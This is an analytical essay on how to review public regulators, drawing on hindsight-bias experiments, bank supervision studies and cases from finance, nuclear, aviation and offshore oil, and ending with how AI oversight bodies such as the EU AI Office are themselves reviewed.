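| Exactly 20 precursor events | 0.002 | 0.089 | Poor, about 48 to 1 |

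Five years of near misses can therefore be as informative as 150 years without a disaster. A count of 14 or 15 near misses would give the reviewer almost no evidence about which kind of regulator this is, but a reviewer who used that as the cutoff would misclassify each kind only about one time in ten.

Reviewers can count only the events that somebody reports. Suppose firms fear the poor regulator and report only about a quarter of its 20 near misses, so it records five. A reviewer who assumed that firms reported everything would treat those five as evidence favouring a good regulator by almost 700 to 1. The good regulator, whose firms trust it enough to report all 10, would appear twice as bad. A regulator that gets firms to report more will also see its count rise, although it deserves some credit for the improvement. Reports may also omit the most useful information, as the captain's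 record did the day before the Lion Air crash.

A reviewer could estimate how many incidents go unreported by reading the internal logs of a random sample of firms and working out what share of the logged incidents reached the regulator. Separating incidents that are easy to hide from those that are hard to hide also helps. If reports of trivial faults double while the number of emergency landings falls, the rise is more likely to reflect better reporting than worse safety.

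The calculation also assumes that near misses and disasters rise and fall together, which may not be true. A nuclear regulator could halve the number of pump failures without making any plant safer in a tsunami, and large tsunamis produce few near misses to count. Precursors are most useful where engineers understand how a small fault leads to a catastrophe.

### Knowing how it ended

The harm from the Federal Reserve's 1996 decision on credit default swaps became obvious more than ten years later. To say something useful sooner, a reviewer has to judge the decision before its results are known. Reviewers who start after the disaster already know how it ended, and experiments suggest that this makes it hard to judge the decision fairly.

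In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, Fischhoff describes giving students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each account had four possible endings. Some students estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Others read the same account plus a sentence stating which ending had occurred. Fischhoff varied that sentence, so it was false for most of these students.

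In one group, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who were told that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff made, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts they thought were important. Students who believed Britain had won gave a good deal of weight to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed it had lost gave it rather little. A reviewer reading an old file could similarly give too much weight to the one memo that turned out to be right.

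He then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it. Another 94 guessed how uninformed students had answered, much as a reviewer must work out what a regulator's staff could have foreseen. Knowing the ending shifted their guesses by 8.7 points.

Later researchers have had mixed results with the second experiment. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures. One failure is Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and the other is from 2024. Both tested a possible link with depression and describe their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight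 Bias Research* (2025), psychologists have found the bias in many other experiments and in real settings such as medical diagnosis. It seems safe to say that the bias exists, but its size is less certain.

Knowing the result can also distort a verdict even when nobody disputes the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students knew the risk of death was 8% in both versions. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

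That sample was tiny, and many of the students remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

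*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment that most resembles a review. In it, 76 Stanford students listened to half an hour of evidence about a new drawbridge. If ice or debris caught under the bridge in winter, the river could flood, but an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

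One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator, and only 24% of them wanted to hire one. A second group heard it as a trial after a flood. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 58% still held the city responsible for not hiring an operator. For a third group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways the event could have turned out. These additions barely helped, and 56% of the group found against the city.

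The participants were students who decided alone, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, prompts people to look for someone to blame. But the students in the trial groups also estimated a higher chance of a flood, so the difference was not only about blame.

### Reconstructing the decision

The accepted remedy is to judge a decision on the information available at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), for instance, advises staff who review cases to consider what their colleagues knew when they made a decision before commenting on it. The standard is right, but in the drawbridge experiment people did not follow it just because they were told to. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* likewise concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, although helping people reconstruct a past perspective might.

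Reviewers can start by rebuilding the file as it stood on the day of the decision: what the staff had read, what they could have learned by asking, which options they had and what each would have cost. They can then give this file to outside experts who don't know what happened next. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a legal version of this, in which the jury that decides on negligence doesn't hear about the accident. They doubt it would work well, because jurors would guess that something had gone wrong.

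A reviewer of regulators can make it harder for experts to guess which cases ended badly by mixing in cases that ended well. For example, the reviewer could take supervisors' files on 20 banks from early 2021, including Silicon Valley Bank, remove the names and ask experienced examiners from elsewhere to rate each bank. If most examiners would have lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating but few of the other banks' ratings, its supervisors were slow by the standards of the time. If they would have lowered half the ratings, its warning signs were ordinary. Some examiners would probably recognise such a famous bank, so this method works better for failures that never made the news.

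A regulator's files have gaps, as Gloster found at the FCA. Officials who expect a review may write their records with the reviewer in mind, and they settle some important matters in conversation. Judging officials only on what they knew would reward a regulator for not finding out, so Gloster also asked what the FCA should have known.

A reviewer should not ignore the outcome altogether, either. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge can't see what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to conceal it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never systematically considered when an outcome is useful evidence about the quality of a decision. For a reviewer of regulators, that depends heavily on access to the regulator's files. A reviewer with no right to see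 them has little to go on except the outcome, which is worth 1.9 to 1 in the example above, while one who has read everything learns much less from it.

### What supervision changed

A regulator's good decisions may still have no effect. Comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones is a misleading way to measure the effect of supervision, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. The heavily supervised banks would look worse even if supervision had helped every one of them. Liberty Street Economics (2020), a blog by researchers at the New York Fed, describes the main challenge as finding differences in supervision that the banks' own performance did not cause.

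Two American studies found such differences in administrative rules not designed for research. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rota for examining state-chartered banks. Since a 1994 law meant to cut red tape, a state agency and a federal one have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. The order is fixed in advance and does not depend on the bank's condition. Both agencies apply the same rules and rate banks on the same 1 to 5 scale, so if one consistently rates the same banks worse, the examiner is probably the cause. The study covered banks with assets of less than $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

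Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners and raised them less often. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported higher capital ratios, lower profits and more bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that federal examiners were making banks deal with their problems.

They also found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that those failed banks cost more to close. This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing states and banks that may differ in other ways. The rota makes the comparison of ratings fair because both kinds of examiner inspect each bank, but for the same reason it can't show which kind caused a later failure. The 2013 draft said that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" how effectively regulators apply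 the rules, while the published version says only that it "may" do so.

State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the version of regulatory capture in which examiners are lenient because they hope for jobs in banking. Levine's comparison of regulators to referees who favour the home crowd fits these findings better than bribery or ambition does, although here the crowd includes the bank's borrowers and those borrowers' employees.

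Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied how much attention supervisors give a bank. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and supervisors in each concentrate on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank may rank near the top by size in a district with few big banks, while a very similar bank ranks tenth in another district. Liberty Street Economics (2016) estimated that a bank in its district's top five receives 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a similar bank ranked lower in its own district.

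Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues measured signs of risk instead of counting failures. The top-ranked banks, which were supervised more closely, had a share of troubled loans roughly 15 to 25% lower than similar banks elsewhere, and their earnings were steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10% drop in the volatility of earnings, which made a bank about as much safer as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The difference was greatest in downturns. The closely supervised banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn less, which is evidence against the complaint that supervision mainly hinders business.

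The two studies probably measured different stages, which would explain their apparent disagreement: tougher examiners were associated with more bad loans, and closer attention with fewer. A strict examination makes a bank admit to bad loans it already has, while years of close attention may discourage it from making new ones. A reviewer who looked only at the year after an examination would wrongly conclude that strict examiners make banks' loans worse.

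Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that being a big bank in a small district might reduce risk in some other way, such as by protecting the bank from competition. They measured supervisors' hours but not how well supervisors used them, and they could not tell which actions helped. They also worked for the New York Fed and used its confidential data, so outsiders cannot easily check a result that is favorable to the Fed.

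Other research at least points in the same direction. Hirtle and colleagues cite a 2014 study of banks on either side of a legal cut-off for more frequent examinations, which found that the banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits. They also cite two 2017 studies, which found that after supervisors closed local offices, nearby banks took more risk and earned less.

All this research measures the average effect of supervision, so it can't show whether the supervisors of a particular bank were at fault. The research was possible because thousands of banks answer to several supervisors under the same rules, and because dates or location determined which banks got more supervision. Japan has only one nuclear regulator, and the United States has only one aviation safety regulator, the FAA, so reviewers have no similar regulator under the same rules to compare them with.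 But a single regulator can create a comparison by introducing a change in stages. If the British nursing regulator gave new guidance on screening complaints to a randomly chosen half of its teams, and to the rest a year later, a reviewer could compare the two halves' decisions during that year.

### Tests written in advance

A regulator can shorten the wait for results by writing down, when it makes a decision, what it expects to happen and what would show that it was wrong. A supervisor who gives a bank six months to improve its liquidity might record that the bank must by then hold enough cash to cover a stated share of its uninsured deposits, and that its rating will drop otherwise. After six months a reviewer can check the bank's cash and whether the supervisor kept to the plan, without waiting for the bank to fail or having to reconstruct the supervisor's reasoning.

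Without a test of this kind, people can explain almost any result after seeing it. The FRAA's draft metrics had no targets, so more compensation for consumers could count for or against ASIC.

A regulator that sets its own tests has a reason to make them easy, so the reviewer or the legislature should approve them. Tests may also need to change, since one written before a pandemic may make little sense during it. The regulator should be able to revise a test as long as the old version stays on record with the date and reason for the change.

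The greater danger is that the test distorts the work, as Goodhart's law predicts. If a regulator promises to halve the average time it takes to screen complaints, its staff can meet the target by working more efficiently or by closing difficult complaints without investigating them. The whistleblower at the Nursing and Midwifery Council alleged something like this about its rush to clear the backlog. The firms a regulator examines react in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' accounts began to change as a federal examination approached, and they suspect some "window-dressing".

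Reviewers can make cheating harder by publishing the standard and keeping the sample secret. The Professional Standards Authority tells regulators years ahead that they must investigate cases fairly, but a regulator can't tidy up its files in advance if it doesn't know which 40 the auditors will ask for. Reviewers can also pair each measure with another that gets worse when staff cheat on the first. For example, they could report the time taken to screen complaints next to the share of closed complaints that an outside auditor would have kept open.

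### When people want different things

Writing a test in advance means deciding what matters, and people disagree about that. State examiners in the American study were more lenient where unemployment was high. A federal official might call this weakness, and a state official could reply that the public also suffers when the only bank in town stops lending during a recession. Better data on the effects of leniency would inform their argument, but they would still have to judge how many lost jobs are as bad as one failed bank.

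The verdict on a regulator can depend entirely on how the reviewer weights its goals. Suppose a reviewer scores a bank supervisor out of 100 on three goals, and the supervisor passes if its weighted average is at least 60.

| Goal | Score | Weight if soundness comes first | Weight if lending comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks stay sound | 80 | 60% | 20% |
| Healthy businesses can borrow | 40 | 20% | 60% |
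| Customers get fair treatment | 55 | 20% | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **67 (pass)** | **51 (fail)** |

The supervisor has the same record in both columns. If fair treatment keeps its 20% weight, the supervisor passes if soundness has a weight of at least 42.5% and fails otherwise. This threshold is more useful to the public than a bare "pass" because people can see whether their disagreement about weights changes the result. For example, people who would give soundness 50% and people who would give it 70% would both pass this supervisor.

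Averages also let a strong result on one goal offset a weak one on another, which some people would reject. If the reviewer required at least 50 on every goal, this supervisor would fail under both sets of weights because it scored 40 on lending. With a minimum requirement on delay, the British nursing regulator would have failed even in the years when it met 17 of its 18 Standards.

A reviewer who chooses the weights after seeing the record can choose the verdict, so the legislature should set them before the review period begins. Legislatures often avoid this because an unweighted list of goals lets politicians with different priorities vote for the same bill. The law gives the FCA three specific objectives, for example, but doesn't weight them. Where the legislature won't rank the goals, the reviewer can publish the separate scores and the 42.5%, and ask politicians whether they fall above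 or below that figure.

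## What the six cases share and where their designs differ

A reviewer can reconstruct a past decision, or test whether a verdict holds under different weights, only if it has the relevant documents and permission to examine individual decisions. The six cases differ widely in how much of this access the reviewer has and in who chooses the reviewer.

| | Australian finance (FRAA) | US banks (Fed inspector general) | London Capital & Finance (Gloster) | British health regulators (PSA) | Japanese nuclear regulator (IAEA) | Boeing 737 MAX (four reviews) |
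|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the review** | Timetable, now every five years | Bank failure that costs the insurance fund over $50 million | Apparent serious regulatory failure, or a Treasury order | Annual cycle, normally with a full review every three years | Government invitation | Two crashes |
| **Who appoints the reviewer** | Minister | The Fed's leaders | The FCA, with Treasury approval | Nobody each time, since a permanent body does the work | IAEA | The FAA, the transportation secretary and Congress, among others |
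| **Who staffs it** | Three part-time members and Treasury staff | Inspector general's staff | Former judge and her team | PSA staff | Foreign regulators and IAEA staff | Foreign authorities, experts, congressional staff, auditors |
| **What it may see** | Self-assessment, requested data, surveys | The agency's records, by legal right | FCA documents and willing witnesses | Case files, but not every internal report | What the regulator supplies, plus agreed visits | From briefings to 600,000 pages of records |
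| **Standard applied** | "Effectiveness and capability" | Why the loss occurred and how the agency supervised the bank | The FCA's statutory objectives, applied to one firm | 18 published Standards | IAEA safety standards | Compliance with rules in some reviews, safety in others |
| **Single cases** | No comment on specific enforcement decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sampling | Not in 2007 | Yes |
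| **Who follows up** | FRAA, at its next review | Inspector general | No continuing office | PSA, at its next review | Another mission, if invited | Inspector general for its own recommendations |

The FRAA and the PSA can examine a regulator that hasn't visibly failed, so in principle they could warn people in time. In practice, both have mostly judged structure and process, such as staff skills, technology and written policies. Gloster and the Fed's inspector general could say what officials had read and which downgrades they had put off, but only after the firm or bank had collapsed.

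A reviewer working to a timetable can still examine more than process, though. The PSA already reads case files, and the FRAA avoids specific enforcement decisions because the law bars it from reviewing them. No standing reviewer could spend more than a year on every firm, as Gloster's team did on one, but it could trace ten closed cases from the first warning to the final decision.

A reviewer's findings seem to depend more on what it reads than on who appoints it. The joint review was critical even though the FAA commissioned it, and Fed staff wrote a harsh report on their own institution. Most of the milder verdicts came from reviewers who relied on self-assessments, meetings and documents that the regulator had chosen. This comparison is partly unfair, because reviewers with deep access usually arrived after a disaster, when there was more to find. But the MAX reviewers all started from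 the same two crashes, and the House staff, who had the internal records, still found more than the Special Committee did. Staff interviews also contradicted the PSA's high score for the nursing regulator, and no disaster had happened between the two.

### Ireland's compulsory peer review

The IAEA reviews a regulator only when invited, but Ireland's central bank, which also regulates financial firms, must by law arrange a review of how it performs its regulatory functions at least every four years. This requirement, in section 32M of the Law Reform Commission's revised *Central Bank Act 1942*, took effect in October 2010, after the country's banking crisis. The reviewer must be another country's central bank, or a person or body that the Bank's governor certifies as appropriate after consulting the minister. Another section of the Act requires the Bank to include any such report in its annual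 performance statement.

Different reviewers have examined different parts of the Central Bank of Ireland. A network of credit union regulators reviewed its work on credit unions in 2015, 2019 and 2023. The 2023 team, from the United States, Britain and South Africa, found that the Bank "remains effective" in that sector, according to the Bank's *Central Bank welcomes outcome of Peer Review* (2024). For 2013 to 2015, the Bank asked a consultancy to summarise five outside reviews by three organisations, according to its *Peer Reviews*.

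The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a review of the Bank's consumer protection work in December 2024. It found the work "well aligned" with international principles and consistent with that of other regulators, according to The Irish Times' *OECD urges Central Bank to add consumer representatives to advisory group* (2024). Consistency with other regulators is reassuring only to the extent that those regulators do their work well. The OECD also assessed a supervisory framework that the Bank was already replacing, according to its *Assessment of the financial consumer protection supervisory functions of the Central Bank*.

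In *Protecting consumers*, the Bank's governor, Makhlouf (2024), said "we put ourselves forward for this review". That shows willingness, but a regulator that can choose both the reviewer and the subject can also steer the reviewer away from its weakest work. There is no evidence that the Bank did so, although serious problems appeared in another part of its work. In March 2026 the High Court refused to confirm the Bank's ban on a senior person at a fund management company, because unfair procedures had irretrievably tainted the process. A tribunal had already criticised the Bank's decision-making, which led to a separate review in 2024. In July 2026 the Bank commissioned Josephine Feehily, who used to chair Ireland's tax authority, to review its enforcement and report by 31 January 2027, according to the law firm William Fry's *Central Bank Enforcement*. Judges and a tribunal identified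 these problems after the people affected had challenged the Bank.

### Australia's five-yearly review of offshore safety

Section 695 of Australia's Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act requires a review every five years of the country's offshore petroleum regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The review must assess whether NOPSEMA has been effective in improving workers' health and safety, the structural integrity of facilities and wells, and environmental management. This is closer to a test of outcomes than most of the standards in the table.

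The latest published review, Deloitte's *2020 Statutory Review* (2021), covered 2015 to 2019. Its main conclusion was that NOPSEMA was "appropriately focused on bringing about improvements". But a regulator can focus on making oil platforms safer without succeeding, so this doesn't quite answer the statutory question. The 2015 review was similarly indirect, finding that NOPSEMA showed "the characteristics of an effective regulator". Changing the statutory question evidently does not solve the problem of attribution.

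Deloitte made 31 recommendations, including that NOPSEMA's separate safety, wells and environment teams work together and that NOPSEMA be able to prosecute company officers who failed to ensure their companies met their obligations. It also listed what had happened to the 2015 recommendations, so the review cycle provides some follow-up even when the reviewer changes.

Critics outside the industry told Deloitte that NOPSEMA prosecuted too rarely, given the number of accidents and injuries. Deloitte found that NOPSEMA had taken other kinds of enforcement action and concluded that the critics couldn't see enough of it. The critics may also have been right that the enforcement was too weak, which better publicity would not fix. Deloitte was more receptive to the oil companies' complaint that NOPSEMA's approval process was inefficient, calling their feedback "compelling".

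Deloitte also warned of "emerging capability gaps" at NOPSEMA in decommissioning old oil facilities and in checking that companies could meet their financial obligations. In September 2019, during the period Deloitte reviewed, the owner of the Northern Endeavour, a floating oil production vessel, went into administration. In March 2020 the resources minister appointed Steve Walker, an offshore regulation expert, to investigate, according to Petroleum Australia's *Minister provides update on the safety of the Northern Endeavour*. He started work before Deloitte did. The five-yearly reviews had not given a warning strong enough to prevent the collapse, though the government called the event unprecedented.

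### Objections to reviewing regulators

The most serious objection in principle is that reviews could threaten a regulator's independence. A minister who dislikes a regulator's decisions could commission a hostile review instead of overruling them, and firms could use the review's surveys to retaliate against the regulator. The usual reply is that a reviewer can criticise a decision without the power to change it. None of the reviewers in the table could overturn a decision on its own authority, and even the PSA has to persuade a court. That formally protects the decision, but a regulator who expects a ministerial appointee to criticise a prosecution might still hesitate to bring it.

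Fixed dates and questions help because they leave a minister less room to order a review as punishment. Keeping reviewers out of live disputes also helps. The FRAA cannot review specific enforcement decisions, even in old cases, whereas Feehily's terms of reference exclude only the specifics of ongoing cases. Feehily's narrower exclusion seems better.

Reviews may also make regulators defensive. If only leniency leads to an inquiry, officials have a reason to be severe with everyone. They might also delay acting until they have enough paperwork to justify themselves, which would look like diligence in the files. Companies told Deloitte that they had to put increasing effort into documents before NOPSEMA would accept them. That could reflect defensiveness or, as NOPSEMA explained it, an attempt to raise standards.

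The Fed's supervisors were afraid to act without certainty before the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank, so the reviews can't have caused that fear. The nursing regulator's alleged rush to clear its backlog is a more worrying example. The PSA's repeated criticism of delays may have added to the pressure, although a backlog of that size would have created plenty by itself. Reviewers can reduce regulators' incentive to be severe by checking for excessive severity as well as leniency. The Irish court criticised the Bank for treating someone unfairly, so Feehily has reason to check for excessive severity.

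Complaints about duplication are easy to understand in NOPSEMA's case. In 2019–20, parliamentary committees, Senate hearings and the national audit office all examined it, according to NOPSEMA's *Cost Effectiveness Report 2019-20* (2021). Australia's chief scientist had also audited how it considered exploration in the Great Australian Bight, and Walker's inquiry began in the same financial year. Responding to each review takes staff time, and NOPSEMA also carried out 217 inspections that year.

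Some of this overlap is useful. If only the Special Committee had reviewed the MAX, the public would have heard that certification was effective. A second review adds much less when it draws on the same interviews and documents as the first. Australia sensibly cut the burden by folding a separate review of NOPSEMA's environmental approvals into the five-yearly one, as NOPSEMA's *Independent reviews* explains. This saves a round of interviews, but one reviewer's blind spot then affects both assessments.

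Governments can also weaken the reviewer. The FRAA lost its members and then its two-year cycle. The cycle was set in law, but the government had enough votes to amend the law, though the need for a bill did at least force a public argument. Ireland's periodic reviews need no permanent staff, so the government can't deprive a reviewing body of resources in the same way. But there may also be nobody in office to press the Bank over old recommendations.

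Capture is harder to see. When the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources advertised for a consultant to review NOPSEMA, it sought experience in reviewing organisations, particularly those in the oil and gas industry or with regulatory duties. People with that experience understand the work, but they may also share the industry's assumptions. The department was also responsible for offshore petroleum policy, and a consultancy that wants its next contract has a reason to be tactful. Using several reviewers with different sponsors gives some protection, as it did in the MAX case, and so does publishing the evidence. Barring anyone from reviewing the same regulator twice in a row would limit cosy relationships, but it would also lose what the reviewer had learned.

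### Features that have evidence behind them

The evidence most clearly favours giving reviewers access to internal records and permission to examine individual cases. At the FAA, the FCA and Japan's nuclear regulator, the most important findings came from documents or interviews that a reviewer without such access would probably have missed. The nursing case also provides good support for confidential interviews with staff, as long as the reviewer asks outsiders as well.

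The evidence for having a permanent body follow up on recommendations is weaker. The US National Transportation Safety Board tracks its recommendations in public, but the FAA can still delay acting on them, and Japan's follow-up mission coincided with other pressures to reform. Recommendations to governments have their own difficulty. In 2020 Deloitte suggested that Australia consider a single offshore regulator, and NOPSEMA's *Summary of opportunities* (2025) was still citing the idea.

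The cases also give some support to fixed triggers. Japan could go without a follow-up before Fukushima, but the Fed could not stop its inspector general from reviewing Silicon Valley Bank. A trigger based on financial loss still overlooks near misses. The best-supported combination is therefore a regular review that samples ordinary cases, with a separate duty to investigate serious failures and near misses, though none of the six cases tested that whole combination.

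Much of the rest depends on argument. Nobody compared a two-year review cycle with a five-year one of the same scope. The argument for independent appointment and secure funding is strong, because the public can't tell an honest self-review from a convenient one, but the Fed's harsh report on itself shows that an insider can be frank. Levine's hope that expecting a review would make regulators behave better is also untested. The cases contain good evidence about which reviewers found problems but almost none about whether the regulated industries had fewer failures as a result.

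## What national AI oversight bodies are charged with, and who reviews them now

Gloster could measure the FCA against the objectives in the Financial Services Act, and the PSA can measure regulators against its 18 Standards. Anyone reviewing a public body that oversees AI would first need to know what it is supposed to do, and that differs between the two kinds of body.

Some AI oversight bodies enforce rules and can demand documents, fine a company or take it to court, so a reviewer can ask whether they used those powers well. Others test AI systems and advise the government. They cannot order a company to do anything, so it would be unfair to blame them when a dangerous system stays on the market, but a reviewer could still ask whether their tests were sound and whether anyone acted on the results.

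| Body | Basis | Main job | Can it compel companies? | Review required by its founding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Enforce rules on general-purpose models and some AI systems | Yes | One evaluation by August 2028 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Test models, do research, advise | No | None in statute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government decision | Test models, develop voluntary standards | No | None in statute |
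| Australian AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Test systems, advise regulators | No | None in statute |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | State law of 2025 | Receive incident reports; sue over breaches | Yes, through the courts | None for the offices themselves |
| California's Government Operations Agency | Two state laws of 2026 | Designate AI verifiers and register AI auditors | It can remove auditors and verifiers | None |

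### Bodies that test and advise

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and research ways to make the models safer. Parliament gave it no powers of its own, so it tests companies' models by agreement.

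In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, although pre-release testing was meant to be a major part of its work. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. A reviewer who found that the institute had run few tests would need the same information to judge whether the institute had been slow or companies had denied it access.

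The National Audit Office, which audits British departments for Parliament, can examine whether the institute uses its money efficiently and effectively. It may not question the merits of government policy, so it could criticise badly run tests but could not consider whether testing should be voluntary.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The department gave it that name in 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards. The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can both audit the center. But both have many other programs to audit, including the department's census and weather service, and no set event or deadline requires them to review the center.

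In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of the most advanced models before release. Companies are asked to submit a model 30 days ahead, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, and an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest developers, all called the order an important step. Their support suggests that the order requires little of them, though they may also have welcomed it because it is sensible.

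Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute within its industry department in November 2025, to test AI systems and advise existing regulators. Unlike the offshore petroleum regulator that Deloitte reviewed, the institute has no statute of its own and no required review. The Auditor-General can audit the department's performance, including the institute's, but chooses which subjects to cover.

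### The EU AI Office

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the Act. Authorities in the member states enforce most of the rest.

The office's first responsibility is general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the Act, the Commission can request documents from the companies that make them, evaluate the models and request changes.

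The AI Office gained a second area of responsibility in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, makes the office the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, with exceptions that include systems used in critical infrastructure and the courts. The second is AI systems that are, or form part of, the largest online platforms and search engines.

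For these systems the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order access to the AI itself. It can impose fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Under the omnibus, the office must have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the usual budget negotiations will decide how much money it gets.

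The EU AI Act aims to improve the EU's internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation, but it does not rank these aims. An office that fined companies often might do well on safety and badly on uptake, so a reviewer's verdict would depend on how much weight they gave each aim.

### What Article 112 requires

Article 112 of the AI Act contains the timetable for evaluating both the law and the office. The main deadlines, from the European Commission's *Article 112*, are these:

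| Deadline | What the Commission must do | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Yes |
| 2 August 2028 | Evaluate how the AI Office functions, whether it has enough powers, and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Report on changes that would make supervision more effective, with attention to national authorities' resources and fines | Every four years |
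| 2 August 2029 | Evaluate the whole Act, including how enforcement is organised and whether a separate EU agency is needed | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | Assess how the Act has been enforced | No |

Most of these tasks concern the rules. The yearly assessment, for example, covers what the law should ban or treat as high-risk, and the AI Office has to develop the method for it. The European Commission's report on one of these assessments describes a method for judging the risk of AI systems, but that method would not help to judge the office.

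The evaluation due in August 2028 is the only one devoted to the AI Office. Article 112 of the Act sets a single date for it, although the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112* describes an evaluation of the office's performance every four years. The Commission must send its report on the evaluation to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The article expressly requires the Commission to publish the 2029 report on the whole Act, but does not expressly require it to publish the report on the office.

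The questions are also narrow. Two of the three are about whether the office needs more powers, status or money. The third, how the office functions, is broad enough to cover its performance, but the Commission could answer it by describing staff numbers and procedures. The Commission does not have to sample cases and check whether the office investigated the right companies or dropped a complaint it should have pursued.

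The omnibus left Article 112 unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, so there will be less to evaluate. Under the final text, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. By then, the rules will have applied to the listed uses for eight months and to AI in those products for one day at most.

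The evaluation will include somewhat more about general-purpose models, because the Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. But a complicated investigation can easily take two years, so the Commission may be assessing an office that has opened cases but closed very few.

The Commission also has a conflict of interest as evaluator, because the AI Office is part of it. The Fed criticized itself harshly over Silicon Valley Bank, but only after the bank had failed, and it could partly blame a predecessor's policies. Neither condition will apply to the Commission in 2028, unless something goes badly wrong first. The conflict will be greater in 2029, when the Commission has to consider whether a separate agency should take over enforcement, which would mean giving up some of its own powers.

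### Outside checks on the AI Office

Article 112 gives outsiders a small role. The Commission must take into account the findings of the Parliament, the Council, a board of national representatives and "other relevant bodies or sources". The last category would include an outside study of the AI Office, so a university or a national auditor could submit evidence in time for the Commission's 2028 evaluation, though the Commission would still write the conclusions.

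The Court of Justice of the European Union has the strongest powers. It can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the office imposes over the systems it supervises. But like the New Zealand courts Reddell described, it is unlikely to catch an office that is too lenient.

The omnibus contains one partial remedy. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules can ask the office to look into it. The office must reply within four months and explain any decision not to act. Its refusals go to the national authority, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. A reviewer who could read them would see which cases the office chose not to act on and the reasons it gave at the time.

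The European Court of Auditors audits the EU's spending, checking both whether the accounts are correct and whether programmes achieve their aims. It has a treaty right to the documents it needs from the Commission. In a May 2024 report on the EU's AI policy, the auditors found that the gap between AI investment in the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and they criticised the Commission's coordination with member states. That report was about investment, and the AI Office had barely started work when it was published. To audit enforcement, the auditors would have to justify it as a question about how well the Commission manages its resources.

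The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of maladministration, such as an unexplained delay. The European Parliament can also set up a temporary committee of inquiry, although the committee's power to compel evidence is limited. Such a committee would be the closest EU equivalent to Gloster's investigation, and it would need a political majority to start.

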